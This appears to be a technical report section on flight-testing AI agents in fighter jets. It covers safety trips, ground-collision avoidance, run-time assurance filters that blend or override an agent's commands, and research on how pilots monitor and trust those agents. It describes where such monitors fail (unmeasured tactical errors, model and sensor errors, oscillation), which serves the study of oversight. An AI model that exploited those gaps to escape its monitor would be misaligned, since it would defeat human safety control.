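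The Air Force also wants agents to operate the radar. Its August 2024 request to industry, quoted by The Aviationist, describes machine-learning software that processes raw radar data and controls the sensor directly. The software could use existing radar modes or experimental ones that are "inaccessible or unachievable by human use". In HAVE HEAT, the agent could influence what the sensor detected only by moving the aircraft. An agent that also points the radar partly determines its own inputs, so if it points the radar badly, it can miss the information it needs to correct the mistake. Testers will also have no pilot's performance to compare with the agent's in modes that humans cannot operate.

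Demand for the X-62 already exceeds the flying time available. In August 2026, more than 80 people from industry, universities and the armed forces attended the first X-62 research symposium at Edwards. According to InternetUA, the organisers had planned to pick three research scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals. Thirty campaigns the size of HAVE HEAT would need 240 flights, whereas ACE made 21 in about ten months. The shortage also affects the quality of the evidence, because a school with many teams waiting has little reason to spend a month repeating one test with an unchanged agent.

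### Standard fighters: VENOM and the Gripen E

In 2022, the commander of the Air Force Test Center was already asking for more aircraft. DefenseScoop's *X-62 aircraft is ‘booked solid’ as a flying testbed for autonomy technology* reported that year that the X-62A had two or three years of work lined up. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, supplies more aircraft by converting standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit lets the pilot change between human and agent control with a switch. DARPA says the kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software.

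The programme followed the usual sequence. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots began flying a converted aircraft in June 2026 to check that it worked properly with the new equipment, and that an agent took control in flight about a month later while a pilot monitored it. The tests at this stage were mainly of the equipment. The announcements do not identify the agent, describe what it did or give the length of time it was in control.

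For an agent trained in simulation, a VENOM jet is a harder test of transfer than the X-62A, because it presumably responds with its own flight characteristics rather than imitating a simulated aircraft's. With several VENOM jets, engineers can also fly an unchanged agent from the same starting point in two jets, and then twice in one jet. If the results differ more between the two jets than between the repeated runs in one jet, some of the variation comes from the airframes. Agents meant for a whole fleet have to cope with such differences.

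The safety case does not carry over as easily. The X-62A has safety trips that monitor over 200 limits and date from the late 1990s, according to The Air Current. VENOM's kit and switch are new, so engineers have to work out, for example, what happens if the pilot moves the switch and the kit keeps sending commands. The unchanged core software helps, because the F-16's own flight computer normally limits angle of attack and load factor whoever is flying. Whether the computer does so for every command from the kit depends on where the kit connects, which DARPA has not described.

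By then, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing had already flown an agent in a front-line fighter. Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew in a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E has a single seat, so the pilot had to watch the agent and manage everything else aboard without the second crew member that the X-62A carries. Three flights are enough to show that the agent's connection to the aircraft works and that a pilot can supervise the agent for a short time, but far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

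### Several aircraft beyond visual range

DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR will test several agents in flight and build up to combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. The longer-term aim is for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, who ran the programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. DARPA also wants AIR to make its models better at predicting results, which would help to improve the weak sim-to-real transfer.

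At long range, collision is less of a danger at first. Two jets 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour take two minutes to meet. That gives a safety pilot time to think, and perhaps to ask the ground team what the agent is doing.

An agent's decisions are harder to judge beyond visual range than in a dogfight, where a pilot can see that the agent has overshot. Turning away from a target may be a mistake or a sound response to a radar warning. The outcome doesn't reliably show whether the choice was good, because an agent can lose after choosing well on bad information or win after choosing badly. To judge the choice fairly, reviewers need to know both what the agent's sensors showed at the time and where every aircraft really was.

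Adding aircraft also multiplies the number of situations. Describing four aircraft takes 29 quantities, so the coarse grid that gave 1.6 million starting conditions for two aircraft gives 3<sup>29</sup>, or about 69 trillion, for four. At a million simulated fights a day, trying each once would take nearly 190,000 years. Developers therefore have to choose which situations to try, and may leave out an important one.

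Agents on the same side also have to be tested together. Two agents that each fly safely beside a human pilot may both turn into the same space, particularly if different companies trained them and they have never flown together. Every pair of aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the number of pairs grows as $n(n-1)/2$, from one for two aircraft to six for four and 28 for eight. A safety pilot in a group of four has to keep track of three other jets while watching how the agent flies their own. Nobody can do that reliably by eye once the groups merge at close range, so software will have to enforce most of the separation.

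## Automatic limits on what the agent can do

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot and pulls it up. Its designers had to model only the aircraft's path, not the pilot's reasons for diving. Engineers use the same principle to protect the X-62A from learned agents, whose decisions are even harder to model than a pilot's.

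### Ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-navigation position, and compares the path with a stored map of terrain heights. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system first prompts the pilot, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5 g climb and then gives control back. Fighters need only this one recovery because they have powerful engines for their weight, as the FAA VAIL Project explains. A heavy transport climbs too poorly to rely on it.

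The system waits until the last moment so that it does not interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. If the speed stays constant, the height needed for the recovery is roughly

$$\Delta H = V t_r \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $t_r$ the time taken to roll upright and $n$ the load factor in the pull. With one second for the roll and a 5 g pull, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second needs about 235 metres, or 770 feet. In a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second, it needs nearly 1,000 metres.

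Popular Science describes two rescues over the Nevada test range that these figures help to explain. In both, the pilot had lost consciousness from hard turning. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. A steep, fast dive can use up most of that height. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

Counts of the aircraft saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ, probably because the sources date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says the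 system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

The developers also had to decide whether the pilot or the system should prevail when their commands conflict. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. Mark Skoog, one of the testers, said that even "the slightest override" in the wrong direction sent the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The team abandoned this approach after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots. The choice is easier for a learned agent, because there is no reason to let the agent override its own monitor.

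The record of Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft without a model of how its pilot makes decisions. But Auto GCAS guards only against hitting the ground, which doesn't move and is already mapped. Human pilots also rarely need rescuing, whereas a badly trained agent could repeatedly fly towards a limit.

### The X-62A's safety trips

Safety trips monitor the aircraft's motion. Hobbs and colleagues give examples for the X-62A and the Learjet such as sideways load, sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side), roll angle, roll rate, yaw and structural limits on the aircraft's surfaces, as well as the load factor, airspeed, angle of attack and control-surface movement mentioned earlier.

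When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, the trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting" because things seem to keep getting worse at first. An aircraft that is rolling or pitching quickly cannot stop at once.

Experiments take place in a smaller envelope inside the aircraft's full flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Suppose the load factor is rising by 5 g per second and the automatic trip takes a tenth of a second to act. The load factor will rise another 0.5 g in that time, so engineers have to set the trip at least 0.5 g below the load factor they want to avoid.

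The Air Force did not change the safety trips when it upgraded the X-62A's computers for machine learning, so the team could fly a retrained agent within hours. Engineers had already worked out what the trips would do at each limit, and the trips respond the same way whichever software sent the command. A retrained agent that performs worse than the previous version will cause more trips and waste more test points, but it is subject to the same limits.

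The argument works only for the dangers that the trips monitor. The trips do not measure the distance to another aircraft or to the edge of the test area, so an agent can fly smoothly towards a collision, well within its limits on load and speed, without causing a trip. In the dogfights, the training rules in the interface software, the knock-it-off limits and the pilots had to guard against collisions.

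### Switching, latched and filtering monitors

Safety trips and Auto GCAS are both forms of run-time assurance, and so is software that only adjusts a command. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs:

| Design | What it does near a limit | When the agent regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Replaces the agent's command with a planned manoeuvre | As soon as the danger has passed |
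| Latched | Replaces the command and keeps control | When a set condition is met |
| Filtering | Changes the command slightly | It usually keeps some control throughout |

A switching monitor can end up alternating with the agent. If the agent dives, the monitor pulls up and returns control, and the agent may dive again. Latching prevents this but keeps the agent from flying for longer. Hobbs and colleagues class the X-62A's trips as switching, but in practice they work more like latching, because the safety pilot keeps control until the crew reconnects the agent.

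All three designs separate safety from performance. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* argues that this lets engineers use advanced controllers sooner, because methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically come years or decades after the controllers.

Another advantage of filters is that they let a test run continue while the aircraft flies along the limit. A trip ends the run, and the team loses the rest of the test point. Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, had a load limiter partly to keep pilots from setting off the safety trips.

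### From a limit to a safe set

The mathematics starts with a function $h$ that measures the margin to a limit. For an altitude floor it is

$$h(x) = H - H_{\min}$$

where $x$ is the state of the aircraft (its position, attitude, roll rate and load factor), $H$ its altitude and $H_{\min}$ the floor. The aircraft obeys the limit as long as $h$ is zero or more. To enforce several limits at once, the software calculates a margin for each and uses the smallest.

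Obeying a limit now is not enough, because the aircraft may already be unable to avoid breaking it. An aircraft 100 feet above its altitude floor, in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, will go through the floor because even a 5 g pull needs 770 feet to level off.

Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the aircraft can always stay within its limits. They call such a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted sequence of commands keeps the aircraft inside the set forever. There are standard ways to construct one when the controls are infinitely strong, but a real aircraft can only roll and pull so hard. Finding the largest such set exactly then means solving an equation, and the computation this takes rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. It is impractical for the Guardrails model, which has eight.

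The alternative is to choose a backup manoeuvre that engineers already know to be safe, and check whether there is still room to fly it. The check has four steps:

1. Take the aircraft's present state.
2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that state for a fixed time $T$.
3. Find the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path.
4. Check that the path ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a steady level turn.

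The result is a new margin,

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0\le t\le T} h(x_b(t)),\; h_b(x_b(T))\right\}$$

where $x_b(t)$ is the predicted state $t$ seconds into the backup manoeuvre, and $h_b$ is the margin for the final condition. If $h_I$ is positive, the aircraft can fly the backup manoeuvre now without breaking a limit. It will also remain safe throughout, because every later point on the path has already passed the check. The set of states with $h_I \ge 0$ is therefore control invariant, and the computer never has to map its boundary. It only has to test the state the aircraft is in, many times a second.

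The set of states that pass the check is smaller than the largest possible safe set, because a better manoeuvre might save the aircraft from some of the states that fail. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes backup behaviour as typically "safe but conservative".

### The backup turn

For Guardrails, the backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, left or right, whichever is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from the geofence, and because it is level, it respects the floor and the ceiling too. In a steady level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the load factor and the radius are

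$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}, \qquad R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is 2 and the turn radius is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.732), or about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence must start the turn at least that far away, plus another 200 metres for every second it spends rolling into the bank. The radius is 4.1 kilometres at 45 degrees and 1.1 kilometres at 75 degrees, but the steeper turn raises the load factor to 3.9, almost the 4 g limit that the pilots flew with.

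The choice of bank angle therefore determines how much of the test area the agent can use. A gentle turn is comfortable but needs more room, so the agent can't use a wide strip along the fence. A steeper turn lets the aircraft fly closer to the fence but leaves little margin if the prediction is slightly wrong.

### Blending two commands

Guardrails mixes the operator's command with the command for the backup manoeuvre:

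$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero far from every limit, so the operator's command passes through almost unchanged. The weight reaches 1 when $h_I$ is zero, which leaves only the backup manoeuvre. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the limit the mixing becomes noticeable.

For example, take an altitude floor with $\beta$ at 0.005 per foot. The operator pushes the nose down with a command of 0 g, and the backup controller asks for 1.5 g:

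| Margin $h_I$ | $\lambda$ | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 0.007 | 0.01 g |
| 500 feet | 0.08 | 0.12 g |
| 100 feet | 0.61 | 0.91 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1.5 g |

At a margin of about 80 feet the mixed command passes 1 g, and the flight path starts to curve upwards even though the operator is still pushing down. The margin in the table is the height by which the aircraft would clear the floor at the lowest point of the backup manoeuvre, not its present height above the floor. In a dive, the margin reaches zero well before the aircraft gets to the floor.

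The filter provably keeps the aircraft inside the safe set. To leave, the aircraft must first reach the set's boundary, where $h_I$ is zero, and there the filter sends only the backup command, which keeps the aircraft inside. The mixed command also stays within the aircraft's permitted limits, because an average of two permitted commands is itself permitted.

The proof applies to any operator, including an unskilled person or a software agent, whose command does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. An agent like PHANG-MAN, which switched between separate networks, may not meet this condition, though the jumps would have little effect near the boundary, where the backup command dominates.

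### The optimisation-based filter

Most filters of this kind do not use a fixed blending rule. They solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the one the operator wanted:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{desired}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The condition on the right limits how fast the margin may shrink. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink at 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet. A margin that shrinks at exactly this rate keeps getting smaller without reaching zero. If some command can always meet the condition, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

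This filter does nothing until the condition is about to fail, and then changes the command as little as possible. A blending filter changes the command earlier, by an amount that depends on tuning. The difficulty is finding a function for which a suitable command always exists. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls this "notoriously challenging" when the controls have tight limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* shows, in simulation, an optimisation-based filter avoiding both another aircraft and a geofence. The paper acknowledges that cutting off commands at the aircraft's limits would lose the formal guarantee. The researchers tuned the filter until its commands looked reasonable.

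Engineers can instead use the backup margin $h_I$ in the optimisation, which restores the guarantee but takes much more computing. The computer must work out how a small change in the current state would alter every later point of the backup path. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) report that this means solving 72 differential equations at each step for the eight-quantity aircraft model. Blending needs only the eight equations that predict the path. Van Wijk and colleagues add that certification rules may exclude software that solves a large optimisation problem in flight.

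### Guardrails in flight

Hobbs and colleagues had hoped that Have Leash would be the first flight test of a filtering monitor on a full-size aircraft. Guardrails, a filter based on control barrier functions, flew on the X-62A from 9 to 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points in five flights. Singletary and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, believe it was the first such filter to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier versions had stopped a quadcopter at a virtual fence when it was flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour.

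The tests followed a build-up, from one limit to several at once. A pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break each limit.

The filter had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard and asked for much more. The engineers used no backup manoeuvre for this limit and cut the command off at 4 g, which led the aircraft to exceed the limit by a fraction of a g, as mentioned earlier.

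**Altitude.** In the ceiling and floor test described earlier, the aircraft stayed within both limits. The weight $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, $\lambda$ fell quickly to zero. While the pilot kept pushing toward the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup command.

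The pilot flew straight at the geofence, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the filter, with $\lambda$ close to 1, held the aircraft on its course.

**Combined limits.** In one test, the aircraft approached the fence and the floor together with its nose about five degrees down. The filter banked it to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to keep it from sinking. In another, the pilot flew at the fence, turned away, then rolled to 75 degrees of bank the other way and flew at it again. A third test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor each time, though it slightly exceeded the load limits.

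The article reports a 100 per cent success rate, which evidently counts the small load excesses as successes. Taken alone, 14 successes in 14 attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five, but that figure is too pessimistic for a filter because engineers can check the equations that determine its response between test points. This lets them interpolate in a way they cannot with a neural network. The flights are fairly strong evidence that the equations describe the aircraft well enough under the conditions flown. Singletary has a commercial interest in the result as chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software.

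The article presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI, and the proof covers both, but human pilots flew all 14 test points. Starting with a person is a sensible first step, and a pilot who sets out to break a limit may test it harder than an agent that reaches it by accident. But a pilot moves the stick fairly slowly, feels the load and understands what the filter is doing. A learned agent may send 10 to 50 new commands a second and could reverse them fast enough to make the bobbing much worse. Kohler does not say whether the safety rules tested in HAVE HOLIDAYS ever changed an agent's commands.

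### Reducing the oscillation

In response to the criticism about bobbing, Singletary and colleagues explain that a filter that took over more firmly near the floor would have flown more smoothly, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there. They also acknowledge that the filter started to act further from the floor than it needed to. Engineers have less reason to trade smoothness for pilot control when an agent is in command.

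A later design keeps the blending but calculates the weight instead of taking it from a tuned curve. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, the computer checks a series of points along the backup path. At each point $i$ it calculates $a_i$, which is negative if the desired command would shrink the margin too fast, and $b_i$, the improvement from switching fully to the backup command. The smallest weight that satisfies every point is

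$$\lambda^{*} = \max_{i:\,b_i>0}\left(-\frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)$$

with zero as the minimum. If the desired command falls short by 2 units at the worst point and the backup command would improve matters by 5, the filter uses a weight of 0.4. It needs 24 differential equations for the eight-quantity model, a third as many as the full optimisation.

Van Wijk and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation of an aircraft flying at a fence at 200 metres per second. With the older blending rule, the weight jumped between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side. The new rule turned it smoothly alongside the fence. The simulation used the same simple equations as the filter, so it shows only that the rule stops the oscillation in the model. A flight test would have to show whether the rule also stops it with the delays of a real aircraft. A remaining weakness is that one weight applies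 to both roll and load factor, so the filter changes the load factor command even when only the roll command is dangerous.

### When the model or the measurements are wrong

The guarantee holds for the filter's model, which treats the aircraft as a point moving at constant speed, with no angle of attack and no wind. Singletary and colleagues say that engineers usually design flight controls with simplified models, and that earlier work gives conditions under which a filter built on a simple model still protects the full system. They would add a margin or a better model of the actuators to keep the load from exceeding its limit.

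Engineers can allow for small errors that they can measure. A quarter-turn at 60 degrees of bank and 200 metres per second takes about 18 seconds, and a wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence would carry the aircraft some 370 metres in that time. Engineers who know the strongest likely wind can draw the fence further in. Loss of speed is more serious, because a slow aircraft may not be able to produce the load factor that the backup manoeuvre needs. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the Guardrails tests, and the team suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

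The filter also needs to know the aircraft's true state, but no real system does, as van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. A fixed extra margin is not quite enough, because errors grow during the prediction. A speed error of 5 metres per second becomes a position error of about 90 metres over the same quarter-turn. Their filter predicts an envelope around the estimated path, wide enough to contain the true one, and requires the whole envelope to stay within the limits. They prove that a safe command always exists if the measurement error stays below a known maximum. However, the envelope leaves the aircraft a smaller area to fly in, and a sensor that fails outright can produce an error above any maximum. The work is theoretical, with simulations only, and does not account for errors in the aircraft model.

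When measurements are bad, designers can correct either the agent's commands or the measurements it receives. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation of about 65 delivery drones on crossing routes. A learned policy kept the drones apart by making each one slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The researchers then corrupted the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres, in the way most likely to hide a collision.

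Both filters first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. One used this situation to overrule the policy's commands, which made almost no difference to the number of near-collisions. The researchers counted a near-collision whenever two drones passed within 100 metres of each other. The other filter gave the policy the dangerous situation as if it were true and left its commands alone, which cut near-collisions by 90 per cent. Zongo and Wei conclude that a policy that has learned to keep its distance responds better than a hand-written rule.

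The result is weaker evidence against Guardrails than it seems, because the command filter looked only one second ahead and had no backup manoeuvre. It could change a drone's speed by only about 2.6 metres per second at each step, shifting its position by less than three metres in that second. Correcting the inputs also offers no guarantee, because it relies on the agent to respond well, and engineers add a monitor because they are unsure that it will. Engineers could combine the two methods by giving the agent pessimistic inputs and separately limiting its commands.

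### Opponents and tactics

The guardrails kept the aircraft within limits that do not move. Singletary and colleagues propose adding collision avoidance, with an evasive manoeuvre as the backup and the distance between the aircraft as the margin. This is straightforward if the other aircraft flies predictably, but in a dogfight it does not. An opponent that can pull 5 g in any direction can be $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 49 \times 5^2$, or about 610 metres (2,000 feet), from its expected position after five seconds. A filter that must be safe against every possible move would have to keep the agent out of a sphere of that radius, which would rule out most close attacks. After ten seconds the radius would be four times as large.

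Engineers can shrink the sphere if they rely on the opposing pilot to obey the training rules. The backup manoeuvres can also conflict. If the fence is on the left and the opponent on the right, a turn away from one leads towards the other, and the filter may have no safe manoeuvre left to blend in. In the Have Raider formation tests, the X-62A carried the Air Force's automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions, but the system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained the main protection.

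Filters also cannot prevent poor tactical choices, because engineers cannot express such choices as a margin $h$. If an agent chases a decoy at a safe height and speed, $\lambda$ stays near zero. A filter can also worsen a tactical position, since a forced level turn away from the fence may expose the aircraft's tail to its opponent.

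## Experiments on the pilots who monitor

Automatic limits act only on quantities that engineers have chosen to measure. When an agent goes wrong in some other way, the safety pilot has to catch the error, so every test of the agent also tests how well the pilot monitors it. In 2021, before any agent had flown the X-62A, researchers working for ACE began to measure how pilots watch an agent.

### What a takeover involves

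To catch a fault, a pilot has to notice that the aircraft is doing something unexpected, judge whether it is an error or an unfamiliar but sound manoeuvre, take control, and fly out of danger. The judgement is easy with an ordinary autopilot, because any departure from the set height and heading is wrong. It is harder with an agent in a dogfight, because the pilot doesn't know its course in advance. The turn in Have Remy surprised an experienced crew but may still have been a good way to dodge the missile.

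Published takeover times vary widely because they cover different parts of the monitoring pilot's work. Kendall's "few tenths of a second" for the best pilots is the time to respond to a signal they expect. Drivers take longer to resume control of an automated car, about 2.7 seconds on average across the 129 experiments reviewed in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). Most of those drivers heard or saw an alarm first, whereas a pilot watching an agent misjudge a pass may get none.

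The longest figure, about 12.5 seconds, comes from the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), which uses military data. This is the time a pilot needs to avoid an unexpected aircraft after seeing it: about six seconds to recognise it and realise that it is on a collision course, four to decide what to do, 0.4 for the hand movement, and two for the aircraft to respond. A safety pilot in a practice dogfight already knows where the opponent is and can agree before take-off which way to break away, so two to six seconds is a fair guess for a fault that the pilot half expects.

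Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,760 feet every second, so 2,000 feet lasts about 1.1 seconds. Suppose they are on a collision course at that distance, and the pilot reacts in 0.3 seconds and instantly pulls an extra 4 g. In the 0.84 seconds that remain, the aircraft moves off its original path by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 32.2 \times 0.84^2 \approx 45 \text{ feet}$$

This is slightly less than the length of an F-16. If the pilot takes a full second to react, the aircraft moves about one foot. A pilot who needs two to six seconds to take over would have to start when the jets were still 3,500 to 10,600 feet apart, and the agent may not have made its mistake by then.

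Other faults leave much more time. The table uses the speeds and turns from earlier examples:

| Fault | Time before the recovery must start | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flies at the edge of the test area from 10 km away, at 200 metres per second | 38 seconds | Pilot |
| Agent dives at 30 degrees through an altitude floor with 7,000 feet of air below it | 19 seconds | Pilot |
| Agent closes from behind at 100 mph, from 2,000 feet | Less than 14 seconds | Pilot and separation limit |
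| Agent turns into the opponent's path in a head-on pass, at 2,000 feet | Less than 1 second | Separation rules |
| Load factor rises by 5 g per second and is 1 g below its limit | 0.2 seconds | Safety trip |

A pilot who is paying attention can probably catch faults that take more than about six seconds to become dangerous. For faster faults, the team has to rely on automatic limits and on rules that keep the aircraft far apart. In a head-on pass, the pilot helps mainly by calling off the run early if the approach looks wrong.

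### The L-29 flights

A pilot who is looking elsewhere misses even a fault that develops over 15 seconds. ACE's plan made this more likely, because the pilot would direct the wider battle while the agent flew the dogfight. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who earned a doctorate at the University of Iowa, called this new role "fighter manager" in a talk reported in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

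ACE studied this role in L-29 jets, two-seat trainers that the university's Operator Performance Laboratory had fitted with sensors. The pilot being evaluated sat in the back, watched the agent fight, and could disconnect it. Test flights took place in March 2021. SoarTech, one of the companies from the AlphaDogfight Trials, led the first phase of the trust research, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

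*Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes the pilot's other task in a related project that used the same type of jet. The pilot directed up to four simulated drones against incoming cruise missiles, while naval officers at a desktop simulator on the ground passed on information about targets. Such a task takes the pilot's attention away from the agent, as a real battle would.

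The main published experiment is by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine pilots took part, and the experiment consisted of nine short combat scenarios in live flight, or 81 runs if every pilot flew every scenario. The researchers used three indicators to see whether they could measure trust during a dogfight instead of asking about it afterwards.

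The first was the time between disconnections of the agent, which Javorsek, who then managed ACE, compared to the miles that a self-driving car covers between interventions. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* reported that he called it a major metric for the programme. If pilots never disconnect the agent in $T$ hours, as happened in the 2023 dogfights, the data show only that the average time between disconnections is probably longer than about $T/3$.

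The second indicator was how much the pilot checked on the agent. Eye and head trackers recorded how long the pilot looked outside, which counted as checking, and the researchers compared this with the time spent on the battle task.

The third was mental workload, which Dideriksen and colleagues estimated on a scale from 1 to 10 using the heart's electrical signals. They treated 4 to 6 as the best range. Lower scores meant that the pilot had too little to do, and higher scores meant that the pilot was overloaded.

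Highland and colleagues were able to record all three during flight, and validated them against conventional trust questionnaires. But they had not yet worked out whether the pilots' trust in the agent was too high, too low or about right.

The indicators are also ambiguous, since a pilot may stop looking outside because the agent seems reliable or because the battle task has become overwhelming. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which parts of a fight raise workload. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to identify them, considering factors such as the distance between the aircraft and the information shown in the cockpit. If pilots check less only when workload is high, they are probably overloaded rather than confident in the agent.

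Asking pilots directly avoids some of this guesswork. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four simulated drones. The experimenters sometimes made the drones' target data misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked if they went 45 seconds without giving a rating. Scielzo and Lin concluded that the ratings were a useful indicator of trust, but a pilot can hardly stop to give one every 45 seconds in a dogfight that lasts two or three minutes. Participants also wore wristbands that took pulse and skin measurements, but the simulator's metal shell caused so much data loss that only heart-rate variability was usable.

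### Who was flying the L-29

In the early flights, the safety pilot in the front seat of the L-29 moved the controls, following flight commands that an AI had generated, so that the pilot in the back would experience the AI as flying. The War Zone and Aerospace Testing International both describe this arrangement. Highland and colleagues write of an "autonomous agent controlling" the aircraft, which can easily give the mistaken impression that the software was connected to the controls.

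Psychologists call this a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, after the man behind the curtain. It is a sensible way to start, because researchers could study a pilot's reactions years before an agent was fit to fly. They could also measure eye movements and workload under real g-forces, which a ground simulator cannot produce.

But the method weakens conclusions about trust in learned agents. A skilled pilot who follows an AI's commands will probably smooth out small jerks and refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, so the evaluated pilot sees a better-behaved agent than the real one. The evaluated pilot also knew that another qualified person sat in front. In a talk that Corridor Business Journal reported, Highland said pilots entrust their lives to the software once a fight begins, but nobody in the L-29 did so to that extent.

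The results also apply only partly to the X-62A's safety pilot, who has no drones to direct and whose main job is to watch. The L-29 experiments are more relevant to how a combat pilot might supervise an agent in service.

DARPA later moved the research closer to the real system. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators to assess how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

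### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is the pilot's attitude towards the agent, while trustworthiness is how well the agent performs in a given situation. Either can change without the other. For example, a reassuring display may raise trust in an agent that has not improved. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* adds that trust should fit the situation in which people will use the system. A pilot might rightly trust an agent to attack from behind but not to make a head-on pass.

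Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, set out the model that SoarTech used, which comes from earlier work by Okamura and Yamada. It has three probabilities:

- $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task.
- $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the pilot's estimate of that chance.
- $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.

A pilot over-trusts the agent when $P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$, and under-trusts it when $P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$. Suppose the pilot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the agent 70 per cent. A pilot who estimates the agent's success rate at 90 per cent will leave it in control when taking over would be better. An estimate of 75 per cent is also too high, but the pilot still takes over, and the model counts only errors that change who flies.

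The difficulty is finding $P_{\text{auto}}$, which the test flights are supposed to measure. SoarTech planned to have a third party estimate it from the agent's past performance in similar situations. ACE's engineers changed the software almost daily, so the past performance would often be that of an earlier version.

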